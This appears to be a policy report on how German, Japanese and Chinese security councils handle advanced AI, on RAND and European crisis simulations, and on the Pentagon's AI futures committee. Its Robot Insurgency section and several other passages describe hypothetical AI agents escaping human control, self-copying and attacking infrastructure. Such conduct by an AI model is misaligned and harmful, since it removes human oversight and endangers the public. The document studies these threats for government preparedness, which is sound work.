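Germany had discussed creating a national security council for years. It already had a Federal Security Council, which mainly approved arms exports, and a "security cabinet" of ministers who met in crises. In April 2025, the parties that formed Friedrich Merz's government agreed to turn the Federal Security Council into a much broader body. The cabinet set up the new council on 27 August, according to the official notice to parliament, the Bundestag's *Einsetzung des Kabinettausschusses Nationaler Sicherheitsrat und Geschäftsordnung des Nationalen Sicherheitsrates* (2025). The new council also took over the security cabinet's work, and the Federal Security Council closed at the end of the year.

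Germany's council is a cabinet committee, like the British one. The chancellor chairs it, and the other members are the head of the chancellor's office and the ministers for finance, the interior, foreign affairs, defence, the economy, justice, digital affairs and development. The armed forces' chief and the heads of the intelligence services normally attend. The council can take final decisions under its rules of procedure (Bundesregierung, *Geschäftsordnung des Nationalen Sicherheitsrates*, 2026), unless the constitution or a federal law requires the whole cabinet to decide. Any member can ask for a meeting, and the chancellor must then decide immediately whether to call one.

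German ministers have more independence than American cabinet secretaries, because the constitution makes each responsible for running their own ministry. The Bundesregierung's summary of the council's rules, *Kernelemente der Geschäftsordnung des Nationalen Sicherheitsrates (NSR)* (2025), therefore describes the council as a project of the whole government, not just the chancellery.

A staff unit in the chancellery supports Germany's council. One of its three sections organises the meetings. The situation section is supposed to combine what all the ministries and agencies know into one agreed account. The foresight section looks for medium- and long-term threats, prepares for them and works out options, with help from think tanks and universities. It also has to keep the National Security Strategy up to date. Of the councils described so far, the German one has perhaps the clearest written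 duty to look ahead, although its rules do not mention AI.

The rules cover technology exports, allowing the council to discuss sales of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, when they are especially important for security. A standing committee of senior officials from seven ministries prepares arms export cases, but the digital ministry is not one of them. This makes sense for tanks, but if the committee ever had to consider exporting an AI system for choosing targets, the digital ministry, which knows most about software, could take part only if invited.

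### Thirteen posts

Meyer and Neumann (2026) make the most detailed criticism in *Der „Faktor Mensch“ im Nationalen Sicherheitsrat*, a paper for the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank. They consider the staff unit's 13 posts, plus liaison officers from the ministries, far too few to produce an integrated account of the situation and organise the ministries' cooperation. The European Union's two centres for intelligence analysis have about 80 and 40 analysts, and the British secretariat has at times had up to 200 staff.

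Meyer and Neumann also object that running the unit is a side job. The head of Merz's private office did it until January 2026, when it passed to Merz's foreign policy adviser, who also leads the chancellery's foreign policy department. That department does not cover domestic security, let alone technology and science. Meyer and Neumann want a national security adviser with no other duties. They overstate the problem slightly by writing that the head of the chancellery chairs the council, when he chairs only its preparatory committee of senior officials, but the rest of their complaint is sound. Rubio's critics in Washington make much the same complaint about his holding two posts.

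The best reply is that the expertise belongs in the ministries, and the unit's thirteen people can ask for it when they need it. Meyer and Neumann themselves accept that a small team with varied backgrounds can cover many subjects if it draws on the ministries that sent its members. The EU centres are also an imperfect comparison, because they write intelligence analysis, while the German unit can combine what the intelligence services have already written. The reply is weaker for unfamiliar subjects, because someone in the unit has to know enough about AI to notice that a cyber agency's test result and an intelligence report about a foreign laboratory are related.

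Before the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, the German ministries and intelligence services involved in the withdrawal from Afghanistan worked from separate assessments. A parliamentary inquiry found that the scenario of a new Taliban emirate did not reach Chancellor Angela Merkel's level before 13 August. The head of the foreign intelligence service said that he had no conversations with her in the 18 months the inquiry examined. Meyer and Neumann argue that there were too few clear warnings about Russia, and that officials often filtered out or softened the most uncomfortable ones on their way up.

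The proposed remedy is a warning officer, one person whose job is to tell ministers that the assumptions behind current policy may be wrong. The United States had such a post in its National Intelligence Council for over three decades from 1979, then abolished it in the belief that warning was everybody's job. The idea fits AI well because most colleagues of an official who forecasts that models will soon do most AI research will find the forecast implausible, and an official on loan who expects to return to a sceptical ministry has reason to tone it down. A warning officer could also be wrong, and a minister who has heard several false alarms may ignore the next warning.

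### AI on the German agenda

Germany's National Security Council first met on 5 November 2025 and adopted a plan against hybrid threats, which are hostile acts short of war (*Measures to counter hybrid threats*, 2025). It put AI on its agenda in response to Mythos, and on 8 June 2026 it decided to create an AI security institute (*Nationaler Sicherheitsrat will KI-Sicherheitsinstitut gründen*, 2026).

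The institute began as a "virtual" body with no building of its own. It uses the staff and structures of the Federal Network Agency, which the government has chosen as the main enforcer of the European AI Act, and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The interior and digital ministries lead the project. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, promised world-class experts who would quickly test models such as Mythos and advise the government.

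The institute is meant to cover both security against attacks and the safety of AI products. The newspaper's example of a product safety problem is a system that suggests a horror film to someone who wanted a children's film. The journalist may only have chosen an easy example, but if officials think of safety this way, their idea of it is much narrower than that of the British institute, which tests whether models can copy themselves to other computers.

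Germany also started from a worse position than Britain. At first the government had no access to Mythos, and the BSI could say only that it was in contact with Anthropic.

The council returned to AI twice. On 6 July it discussed the "strategic handling" of advanced models, and *Nationaler Sicherheitsrat berät über Ukraine und KI* (2026) reports that the government gave no details. On 3 November it continued work on the government's ability to respond to crises, taking account of recent developments in AI security, according to *Nationaler Sicherheitsrat berät über Nato-Verteidigungsplanungen*. At the same meeting it supported the responsible military use of AI and a technologically innovative, internationally competitive arms industry.

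The council has taken up AI, but it is less clear whether it has taken up Germany's dependence on American models. The subject would fit under "strategic handling", and Mythos gave ministers an obvious reason to raise it, but the government has announced no decision about it. Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesregierung* (2026) reports that when reporters asked in September about new warnings from AI experts, a government spokesman favoured solutions among the G7 countries and the digital ministry pointed to the new institute.

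Germany lacks a rule on who receives the institute's findings. Bitkom (2026), a position paper by the German digital industry's association, proposes that the institute produce regular reports on the state of frontier AI for the chancellery, the council and the main ministries. These reports would give the council's situation section material for its work. Bitkom's members include companies that build and sell AI, so they have an interest in what the reports contain, but the proposal is sensible. Without it, a finding has to pass from an agency through a ministry to the chancellery, much as the warnings about Kabul had to.

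### Secrecy and the Bundestag

The German government announced in October 2025 that the new council would deliberate and decide in secret, as its predecessor had (Table.Media's *National Security Council will meet in secret like its predecessor body* (2025)). Müller-Hennig, in *Den Nationalen Sicherheitsrat auf Strategieentwicklung ausrichten*, wanted a formal link between the council and parliament, and a law to establish the new system. The cabinet provided neither and relied instead on rules of procedure that it can change alone.

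The council can publish its decisions, a power the government presents as new, and a spokesman summarises its meetings. That is how the public knows about the AI institute. But the rules oblige the government to inform the Bundestag only about arms exports that it has approved after the council considered them. For these, it normally has to give the type and number of goods, the buyer's country, the companies and the total price. Members of parliament have received only two words, in quotation marks, about the handling of advanced AI models.

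### China's two party commissions

In China, Communist Party bodies make the important decisions and the ministries carry them out. Two of these party bodies deal with AI, each with a different focus.

The Central National Security Commission is China's nearest equivalent of a national security council. Its chair is Xi Jinping, who leads both the Communist Party and the state. The commission coordinates security policy among party and state institutions and advises the Politburo, the party's leadership body of about two dozen people, according to Trivium China's *Feeling AInsecure* (2023).

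The Chinese Communist Party announced the Central Science and Technology Commission in March 2023, in a reform that also reorganised the Ministry of Science and Technology. China Policy, which summarises the published plan, describes the commission as the Central Committee's body for decisions and coordination in science and technology. It guides the national innovation system and considers major strategies, plans and policies. The commission consists of party leaders and ranks above the ministries, and the slimmed-down science ministry serves as its office.

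*Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) finds that the party had prepared these changes carefully for several years, so they were not a hurried response to the American chip controls of October 2022. At most, the controls made the changes seem more urgent.

### From "AI security" to emergency planning

BNN Bloomberg reported that the security commission mentioned AI publicly on 30 May 2023, at its first meeting since Xi began his third term as party leader. According to the official account from China's State Council, members called for better "security governance of network data and artificial intelligence" and for faster work on a national system to monitor risks and give early warning. They also adopted guidelines on building that system.

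The text may not be a response to the risks of frontier AI, even though ChatGPT had appeared six months earlier. It mentions AI in the same phrase as network data, directly after political security, which in China means above all keeping the party in power. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the phrase could cover a chatbot that criticises the party as well as a model that people cannot control. The members also spoke of preparing for "worst-case and extreme scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China calls for stronger security measures to deal with risks from AI* (2023), but they were talking about national security in general.

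In 2023 AI had been one item in a general statement about security, but by 2025 the language was more specific. In February the party and the government issued a revised national emergency plan that lists AI security among the risks, along with older ones such as epidemics. In April Xi told a Politburo study session on AI that China should build systems to monitor the technology itself, warn of its risks and respond to emergencies, so that AI remains safe, reliable and controllable.

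China's national emergency plan formally covers AI emergencies, and neither Japan's AI law nor Germany's council rules contains anything as direct. Local governments and ministries have to take the plan into account when they write their own. But it covers emergencies of every kind, and officials would still have to know what counts as an AI emergency, who can order a company to switch off a model, and how quickly.

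### What secrecy leaves unknown

Goodrich (2024), in *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission*, calls the science commission a secretive party organisation. The public learned of its first meeting, in July 2023, only when the science ministry's website mentioned that officials were studying the outcome. The party did not name the commission's leader until June 2024, 15 months after the commission's creation. According to the encyclopedia article *Central Science and Technology Commission*, the leader is Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier.

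Outsiders therefore do not know how often either commission discusses AI, or what their members think about the speed of progress. They do not know whether anyone has given Xi a forecast like those of the AI Futures Project, or whether he believed it. They also do not know who tests Chinese models for the security commission. A network of Chinese research institutes has represented the country in international work on AI safety since 2025, but it is not publicly known whether its results reach the commission. There is also no public rule for settling disagreements between the two commissions, for instance if the science commission wanted a laboratory to train a larger model and the security commission thought it too dangerous. Xi could settle such a disagreement, and may already have done so.

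Under the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026, an American official might have to report an escaped agent to Beijing without knowing which body would assess the warning.

The secrecy has other drawbacks. The Diplomat (2023) expected the commission to be extremely opaque and to seek direct control over research and industry in key fields, putting the party further above the government. Neil Thomas, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, makes a more balanced argument in South China Morning Post's *Mystery around China’s new science and tech body a sign of secrecy*. Central decisions could direct money to priorities such as AI and semiconductors, but they could also discourage entrepreneurs and crowd out promising research that leaders have overlooked. Secret policymaking also makes the United States more suspicious of Chinese research. Another analyst made the fair point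 in the same article that the commission would probably be no more opaque than the rest of the Chinese government, but that still leaves Chinese policy hard to understand.

### Three places for technology

| Question | Japan | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who convenes? | The secretariat, through its economic division | The chancellor, with a small staff unit | The two party commissions |
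| Who supplies technical judgement? | The AI Safety Institute and the ministries | The new AI institute, using two agencies | Mostly unknown |
| Who plans for fast progress? | Perhaps the think tank due in 2027 | The foresight section | A warning system whose details are secret |
| Who decides? | The prime minister and cabinet; ministries apply the law | The council, or the full cabinet where the law requires it | Party leaders, above all Xi |
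| Who scrutinises? | Parliament, which questions a responsible minister | The Bundestag, with a right to reports only on arms exports | No independent body |

Suppose each government learned that a foreign AI agent could take over the software that controls power grids. In Tokyo the economic division would know which ministry to call, and that ministry would already have a list of the grid operators and records of some of their equipment. A standing unit has this advantage because it has worked on one subject for years. But the division sees technology mainly as something that foreigners can withhold, steal or tamper with. An agent that attacks from outside is also a matter for the cyber agency and the AI headquarters, so the division might not be the first to hear of it.

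Germany could convene the relevant ministers more easily, because the digital, interior and economy ministers are all council members and any of them can request a meeting. The council's remit is broad enough that nobody would have to prove the problem belongs there. But the remit also covers Ukraine, NATO, space and riots, and the 13 people who prepare the meeting would have to learn the subject within days. How well they did would depend heavily on the new institute.

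The Chinese system could probably act fastest once Xi had decided. A party commission does not have to persuade ministers from another party or wait for a legal basis, and it can instruct companies as well as ministries. What happens before the decision is uncertain. The same party leadership has told officials to make China strong in AI and to warn of its dangers, and an official who thinks a prestigious project should stop has to tell the people who approved it. Japan and Germany also have this problem, but there a minister, a journalist or an opposition politician can raise the question from outside.

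## Simulated councils facing advanced AI

No national security council has yet had to manage a large crisis caused by advanced AI, so researchers simulate such crises to let officials practise. The American research organisation RAND has done this most often. In its exercises, players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group just below the full American council. RAND's European branch and Canada's Privy Council Office have helped run related events for European and Canadian officials.

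### How a "Day After" exercise works

The format predates concern about AI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise in which security officials and people from telecommunications companies worked through a hypothetical information war during a regional conflict.

The AGI version lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Between 10 and 16 people play the cabinet secretaries, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Each player represents a department's interests but does not have to imitate the real secretary. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that is otherwise much like the present.

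In the first turn, an expert briefs the players. They ask questions, discuss options that their fictional staff have prepared, and advise the president on how to respond. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players repeat the process. The facilitator then asks what they now think of their first decision. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis began.

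Notetakers record all this. RAND's analysts then look for the judgements the discussion depended on, the capabilities the players wished they had, and the plans, or "playbooks", that somebody should have written beforehand.

According to *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), RAND studies crises because the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the government to handle mainly through policies made in advance, and American policy will more likely develop in response to particular incidents. Short exercises let RAND put the same incident to many different groups.

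According to Girven, a member of the RAND team, RAND had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios by October 2025, with more than 1,400 hours of play. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total at "hundreds" of sessions, held for policymakers, companies, academics and foreign partners. The reports on the three scenarios below cover only 20 sessions. All three reports have the main title *Infinite Potential*, which is RAND's name for the platform that runs the exercises.

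### Two Moonshots

RAND ran this scenario six times. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company tells the government it has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI and asks for direct support.

Both turns depend on a technical claim that the players could not easily check. The Chinese government can spend $200 billion, but the 12-month deadline makes sense only if AGI is already close. The American company wants the government's help, so it has a reason to overstate what its model can do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players first had to decide how far to believe such claims. They also debated what was holding American companies back. Players often proposed more investment and looser energy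 regulation, and some saw a case for giving the companies sensitive or even classified data.

The players' recommendations depended largely on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. That country might, for example, use AGI to speed up its own research and pull further ahead. But if rivals could copy the system within a few months, being first would matter much less. Players who expected a lasting advantage were more willing to consider measures that would help American AI but make a conflict with China more likely.

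The players also disagreed about how much time the president had, partly because they defined AGI differently. A player who took it to mean a system that could already replace most researchers might think a decision was due that week, while one who thought the company had only passed a difficult test could reasonably wait for a second opinion. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

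The players also disagreed about safety. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow the Chinese programme or speed up the American one. Those who stressed the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

Two secretaries could believe the same intelligence report and still give the president opposite advice, such as to fund the company immediately or to call Beijing. Better intelligence on the Chinese programme would not settle their disagreement, which is about what AGI would do once somebody had it. An independent test of the company's model would help a little more, by showing whether it can do what the company says. But the players also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI gives a durable lead, which requires a forecast of how fast competitors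 would catch up.

Bypassing procedure has drawbacks that are easy to miss in a two-hour discussion. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, for example, American defenders lost access to them. The Two Moonshots players who wanted speed may have been right about the deadline but overlooked a drawback like this. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, has since recommended a separate exercise on the most dangerous option, American intervention to stop China from developing AGI.

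### Robot Insurgency

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues describe four sessions that RAND held over two months from spring 2025. The scenario opens with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack without human control. The agents are spreading through computer networks worldwide and taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

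In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | What they wanted from China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to act first around Taiwan | Nothing; it is the opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Membership of the coalition |
| An AI agent that nobody controls | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Rapid, close cooperation |

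The government could not do all of this at once. If it sent forces towards the Taiwan Strait in the first week, China would be much less likely to help when the agents turned out to be responsible. Players in every group therefore suggested that the government invest in tracing AI-enabled attacks faster. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was behind this attack, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered. Fear of a second attack pushed them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures.

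All four groups wanted to switch off vulnerable machines but were unsure the government could. They did not know which systems were most at risk, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors for lack of anything better. That list is far too general to identify individual facilities to disconnect, such as pumping stations. Private companies own most of this equipment and foreign companies made some of it, so a shutdown would need their cooperation. Two groups discussed building off-switches into machines in advance, but worried about security and civil rights.

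The second turn exposed more gaps. Every group wanted to strike back at the agents, but none was sure how. Ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. The players wanted a way to work out what the agents were trying to achieve, and rules of engagement for an opponent that was not a person or a state. They also wanted backups for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing set up before the crisis.

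Players in two groups disagreed about the public's role. Some would have asked citizens to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that this would wreck equipment the country needed. Only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks its plan depended on. This was a serious oversight by the other three, because all four plans required large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments.

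Smith and colleagues do not record what each group finally recommended to the president, so their report is more useful as a list of obstacles than as a guide to policy.

The real attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was far smaller than the simulated one, but the attacker was also unknown at first. Players in the exercise noted that attribution would depend on information held by the owners of the affected networks, and perhaps on AI companies' expertise. The new incident channel between Washington and Beijing resembles the one players asked for, though there is no evidence that the exercises led to it.

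### Viral Uplift

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario that RAND ran in ten sessions with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. Somebody has used AI to generate a virus and accidentally released it, causing a pandemic, and several governments and other groups are racing to acquire similar weapons. The council must control the disease and limit the arms race at the same time, and the two aims can conflict. For instance, publishing research on the virus might help both vaccine developers and weapon makers.

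The players disagreed about whether AI was a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. If AI only makes existing work on biological weapons easier, the government might need to do more of what it already does, such as watching groups known to want them. If AI enables many people to make these weapons who never could before, there may be too many people to watch. This disagreement influenced another, over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them. Players also argued about when an attack or a weapons programme should trigger retaliation, and how much scientific and commercial progress to sacrifice for security.

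The players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, to detect outbreaks before they spread widely. They also wanted to track who was acquiring the weapons and to expand intelligence and counterintelligence. According to a third-party summary, ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential* (2026), players thought the United States probably could not contain advanced AI capabilities. They preferred to build resilience, for example through more medical countermeasures and partnerships with companies.

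The preference for resilience contrasts with chip controls and the restricted release of Claude Mythos, both based on the assumption that containment can at least gain time. But containment looks hopeless in the scenario because the virus is already loose and others are pursuing the weapons when the meeting starts. Players who met a year earlier in the story might have given more weight to restricting models. The case for early warning is sounder, since early warning would also help with natural outbreaks.

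### Exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, adapted the method for three European governments. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members, a format that suits systems in which ministers decide together. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

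The scenario concerns FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that the government has publicly backed and helped to fund. Criminals are using it for large-scale cyberattacks. In the first turn, ministers can still influence the developer, but doing so means admitting that they backed a dangerous product and damaging a company they consider strategically important. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Anyone can download and run it, so the government can no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company.

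This is a less exotic crisis than Robot Insurgency, and the officials still lacked several basic things.

| What officials lacked | What happened in the exercise |
|---|---|
| An agreed point at which AI incidents become a national crisis | They spent time debating what they were facing |
| A review of how exposed government systems and infrastructure were | They could not decide what to protect first |
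| Their own means of testing the model | They relied on the developer's assessment, which could be biased |
| Rules on what a developer must report | They knew only what the developer chose to share |
| International arrangements that could start quickly | Negotiations were too slow for the crisis |

The officials found specific advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than a general warning or silence. They also suggested that a government that funds or buys a model could require the developer to share more information. They did not settle whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with trusted allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries.

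The British institute helped to develop an exercise which found that governments need independent testers, and is one itself. The scenario also made this conclusion likely, because the developer controls all the evidence in it. But real events support the conclusion, since Germany at first had neither access to Mythos nor an institute to test it. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* similarly argues that Europe has legal authority over AI but no testing body that companies and security agencies trust with their most sensitive models.

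### A scenario day in Ottawa

Canada's Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet, held an event on 26 March 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. The organisers asked officials to think about the longer term. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

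Nobody played a minister. The participants discussed possible worlds in 2030 that differed in how capable AI had become, how well people could control it, and how many developers were at the frontier. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe five:

- AI progress stalls at about the 2025 level, though more people and organisations use the technology.
- AI comes close to AGI, and society depends on it heavily.
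- Two or more developers have superintelligence and can control it.
- One developer has a superintelligence that it can control.
- People cannot control a superintelligence.

The discussion of the scenario in which AI progress stalled may have been the most useful for a government that distrusts forecasts. Its participants concluded that the spread of existing AI would transform national security even without further progress. It could make infrastructure dependent on a few systems and give lone criminals new abilities. Canada could prepare for this without believing that AGI was near. The participants who discussed an uncontrollable superintelligence feared that events would move much faster than officials could decide, and wanted networks and supplies that did not depend on computers.

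At the end of the exercise, participants called for earlier warning and for objective milestones that would each trigger an agreed response. They wanted companies and their employees to be able to report incidents without punishment, and better exchange of information between security services and the private sector. One suggested an "AI mission office". Several said this was the first time people with such different backgrounds had discussed these subjects together. Evidently the government had no regular meeting for this that these participants knew about.

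The discussion also revealed the participants' assumptions. Those who considered a superintelligence under Chinese control could think of no benefits, and some called it the worst thing that could happen. Several thought American control would be safer because the United States was an ally with similar values. Asked what would happen if American politics changed, some suggested that Canada could only hope to stay on good terms with the United States. The American restrictions of June 2026 later applied to allies too.

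People have already cited the Ottawa workshop for more than it can support. *What Security Benefits or Risks Should the Government of Canada Consider*, from the Canadian policy forum Network for Strategic Analysis, says the exercise concluded that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years. But Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote that governments must prepare for a full range of outcomes, including the possibility of such systems. Three of their five scenarios assumed superintelligence by 2030, so the workshop is no evidence that it will arrive by then. Policy Horizons Canada, the government foresight unit whose staff led two of the Ottawa discussions, offers the scenarios in its *Foresight on AI* (2026) "not as predictions" but as a way to question assumptions.

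### Selected players and scripted facts

The players differed from a typical cabinet. Of the 50 people in the four Robot Insurgency sessions, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts, 15 of them junior. All 11 players in one session had government experience, but only one of 12 in another did. RAND mostly looked for people whose offices dealt with AI or who had shown an interest in it, and it followed recommendations from those it had invited. A real Principals Committee might include several people who had never thought seriously about AGI and who would spend the first hour doubting that it mattered.

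The analysts were not neutral either. RAND paid for the work with its own income and with gifts from donors including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long funded research on the dangers of AI. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. Even without such influence, the scenario leaned in a particular direction, because Smith and colleagues chose to emphasise the loss of control over AI. They say so openly, and admit that it is unclear how this might happen.

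In the second turn, an expert also tells players that uncontrolled agents are responsible, so they can plan with a certainty that real officials would not have. In a real crisis, intelligence agencies might disagree for weeks about who or what was responsible. Even in the first turn, RAND asks players to consider who carried out the attack, so it is unsurprising that every group discussed attribution. The incompatibility of their preferred responses is more informative.

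Players face no consequences for bad advice. A real defence secretary who recommends moving forces towards Taiwan has to think about the people who may die there, and a real treasury secretary has to deal with the market reaction to a shutdown. Which way this biases the results is unclear. Players may be bolder than real secretaries, but they may also find it easier to propose cooperation with China because they would not have to defend it before Congress.

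Four sessions are also too few to explain why groups differed, especially as RAND made small changes to the scenario between them. Smith and colleagues accept this and will not judge which policies are best until they have many more runs. More runs would solve only part of the problem. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, another exercise about possible AI futures, which facilitators had led over four years. They conclude that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial. One unusual group is unlikely to explain a pattern across 43 games, but if the designers' rules make racing dangerous, more games will keep producing the same result.

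### Missing information and authority

Some findings matter even if AI agents never escape as they do in the scenario. If former deputy secretaries do not know who could order a shutdown of delivery robots, officials can look up whether any law gives someone that power. They can also check whether a usable inventory of the machines exists and whether anyone in Washington knows whom to call in Beijing. These checks take little effort.

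A gap is also more credible when it appears in different scenarios. Players in Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and the European exercises all lacked a quick, independent way to assess an AI model. European officials and the Ottawa participants both wanted agreed thresholds for action, even though CIGI's workshop used a different method from RAND's. This agreement is better evidence than one group's preferences, though the groups are not fully independent because people who work on AI policy read the same reports.

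The exercises cannot show how likely any of these crises is, what a particular president would do, or whether the capabilities players asked for would work. Every Robot Insurgency group, for example, wanted a means of attacking the agents, but an effective one may not exist.

These exercises also assume much preparation that a real council might lack. The adviser has already convened the right people, an expert is ready to brief them, and their staff have written the options. In Washington after the 2025 cuts, a small staff would have to write those options, and it might be unclear who should call the meeting. An exercise could test this preparation by starting a day earlier, with working-level officials who have to find the facts, draft the options and decide whom to invite.

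RAND plans a different change to Robot Insurgency. In future sessions, some players may be able to trace the attack quickly, and others may receive finished playbooks to criticise. This would help test what earlier players requested. If groups that know the attacker's identity on the first day still recommend incompatible responses, faster attribution would be less useful than the earlier players thought.

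## Who is asked to forecast advanced AI, and proposals for reform

In RAND's exercises, players wanted to know how quickly a rival could copy a powerful AI system. Officials cannot learn this from tests of today's models, so someone has to forecast it. The Pentagon has the clearest duty in the American government to do so, and Congress created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee there in December 2025. The law that created the committee seems to be the only one in the US that requires officials to plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI). But AGI would affect many departments besides Defense, and since 2021 commissions and researchers have proposed several bodies that would look ahead for the whole government.

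### The Pentagon's steering committee

The committee comes from the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law in which Congress sets military policy. An earlier proposal, LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025), would have named it the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". Negotiators from both houses chose the broader name in the compromise described in DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025).

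*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), as published in AGORA, gives thirteen senior posts fixed seats on the committee. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The other members include the second-in-command of each armed service, the officials responsible for research, intelligence, purchasing and the budget, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The defence secretary can add more people from the department and from defence innovation centres, but no other department has a seat.

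The committee must analyse where AI is going over several time horizons, including frontier models, software agents, new kinds of chip and the infrastructure that future systems would need. It must also assess what America's adversaries will do with AI, including any attempt to build AGI, and find ways to defend against it. For the Pentagon, it must work out how advanced AI would affect commanders and write a policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones. Its strategy must cover how people could override such a system and what resources the department would need.

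The defence secretary had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. It must meet at least once every three months, so it should have met at least twice by October. There seems to be no public report of a meeting, though the act does not require the Pentagon to announce meetings. The deputy secretary must report the findings to Congress's defence committees by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The report from Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force to Donald Trump could be due as early as the next day.

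The act does not define AGI, though according to Lawfare an earlier version defined it as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks". Without a definition, two committee members could agree on a date for AGI while expecting different things. Trump's order to call all AI "super intelligence" may add to the confusion. In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, but *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (Military AI, 2026) reports that the office's mission did not change. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. If the committee has to use it for all AI, it will need another term for the systems that Congress asked about.

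The act also gives the committee no staff of its own, so its members' offices have to do the work. Some of the relevant offices are understaffed. The office that oversees the responsible use of AI in the armed forces had filled only 3 of its 10 posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), which describes an audit for Congress.

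Forecasts from inside a department can also become political. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that on 23 September the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, rejected a slowdown in AI development as "unilateral disarmament" and said the American technology industry is "going to stay ahead." Stanley's post has a seat on the committee, which must assess whether China could catch up. He may well be right, but analysts with contrary evidence could feel the same pressure that Clayton's analysts might. The other twelve seats reduce this problem somewhat, as does the duty to publish, because outside forecasters can check any reasoning in the unclassified part.

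A more basic weakness is the timetable. The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts substantially between August and November 2026, but the act requires only one report and closes the committee on 31 December 2027. That is about when AI will start to do most AI research if the fastest forecasts are right, and years too early if progress is slower. Congress could extend the committee, and drafts of the next defence act already include provisions on adversaries' AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

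### From the Pentagon to the council

The act directs the findings to Congress and specifies no route to the National Security Council, but informal routes exist. The deputy secretary of defence attends the Deputies Committee and could present a forecast there. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, sits on the steering committee as under secretary for research and engineering and also helps to lead Clayton's task force.

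Both routes depend on one person deciding the subject is worth raising. Suppose the committee concluded that within a year a commercial model would probably be able to design new weapons. The Pentagon could change its purchases and training without asking anyone. But Commerce would have to consider export controls, Energy would worry about nuclear designs, and State would need to tell allies. If the deputy secretary treated the finding as military planning, the other departments might not learn of it until the report was published, or might miss it altogether if it was in the classified annex.

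Clayton's intelligence analysts are separately assigned to study foreign AI, and neither they nor the Pentagon committee has to compare results. Two independent estimates of China's progress would be useful to the principals if someone presented them side by side. The national security adviser could arrange this with a short instruction, without a new law.

### Five problems with conflicting solutions

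A council told that AGI is two years away must still work out which dangers concern it. Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks, gave a Senate subcommittee a list of five national security problems. The table lists the problems from Mitre (2025), *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, and adds simple examples of plans and how they might backfire.

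| Problem | What could happen | Example of a plan | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | One country suddenly gets a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves its enemy unable to retaliate | Build it first | Rivals fear an attack and prepare to strike early |
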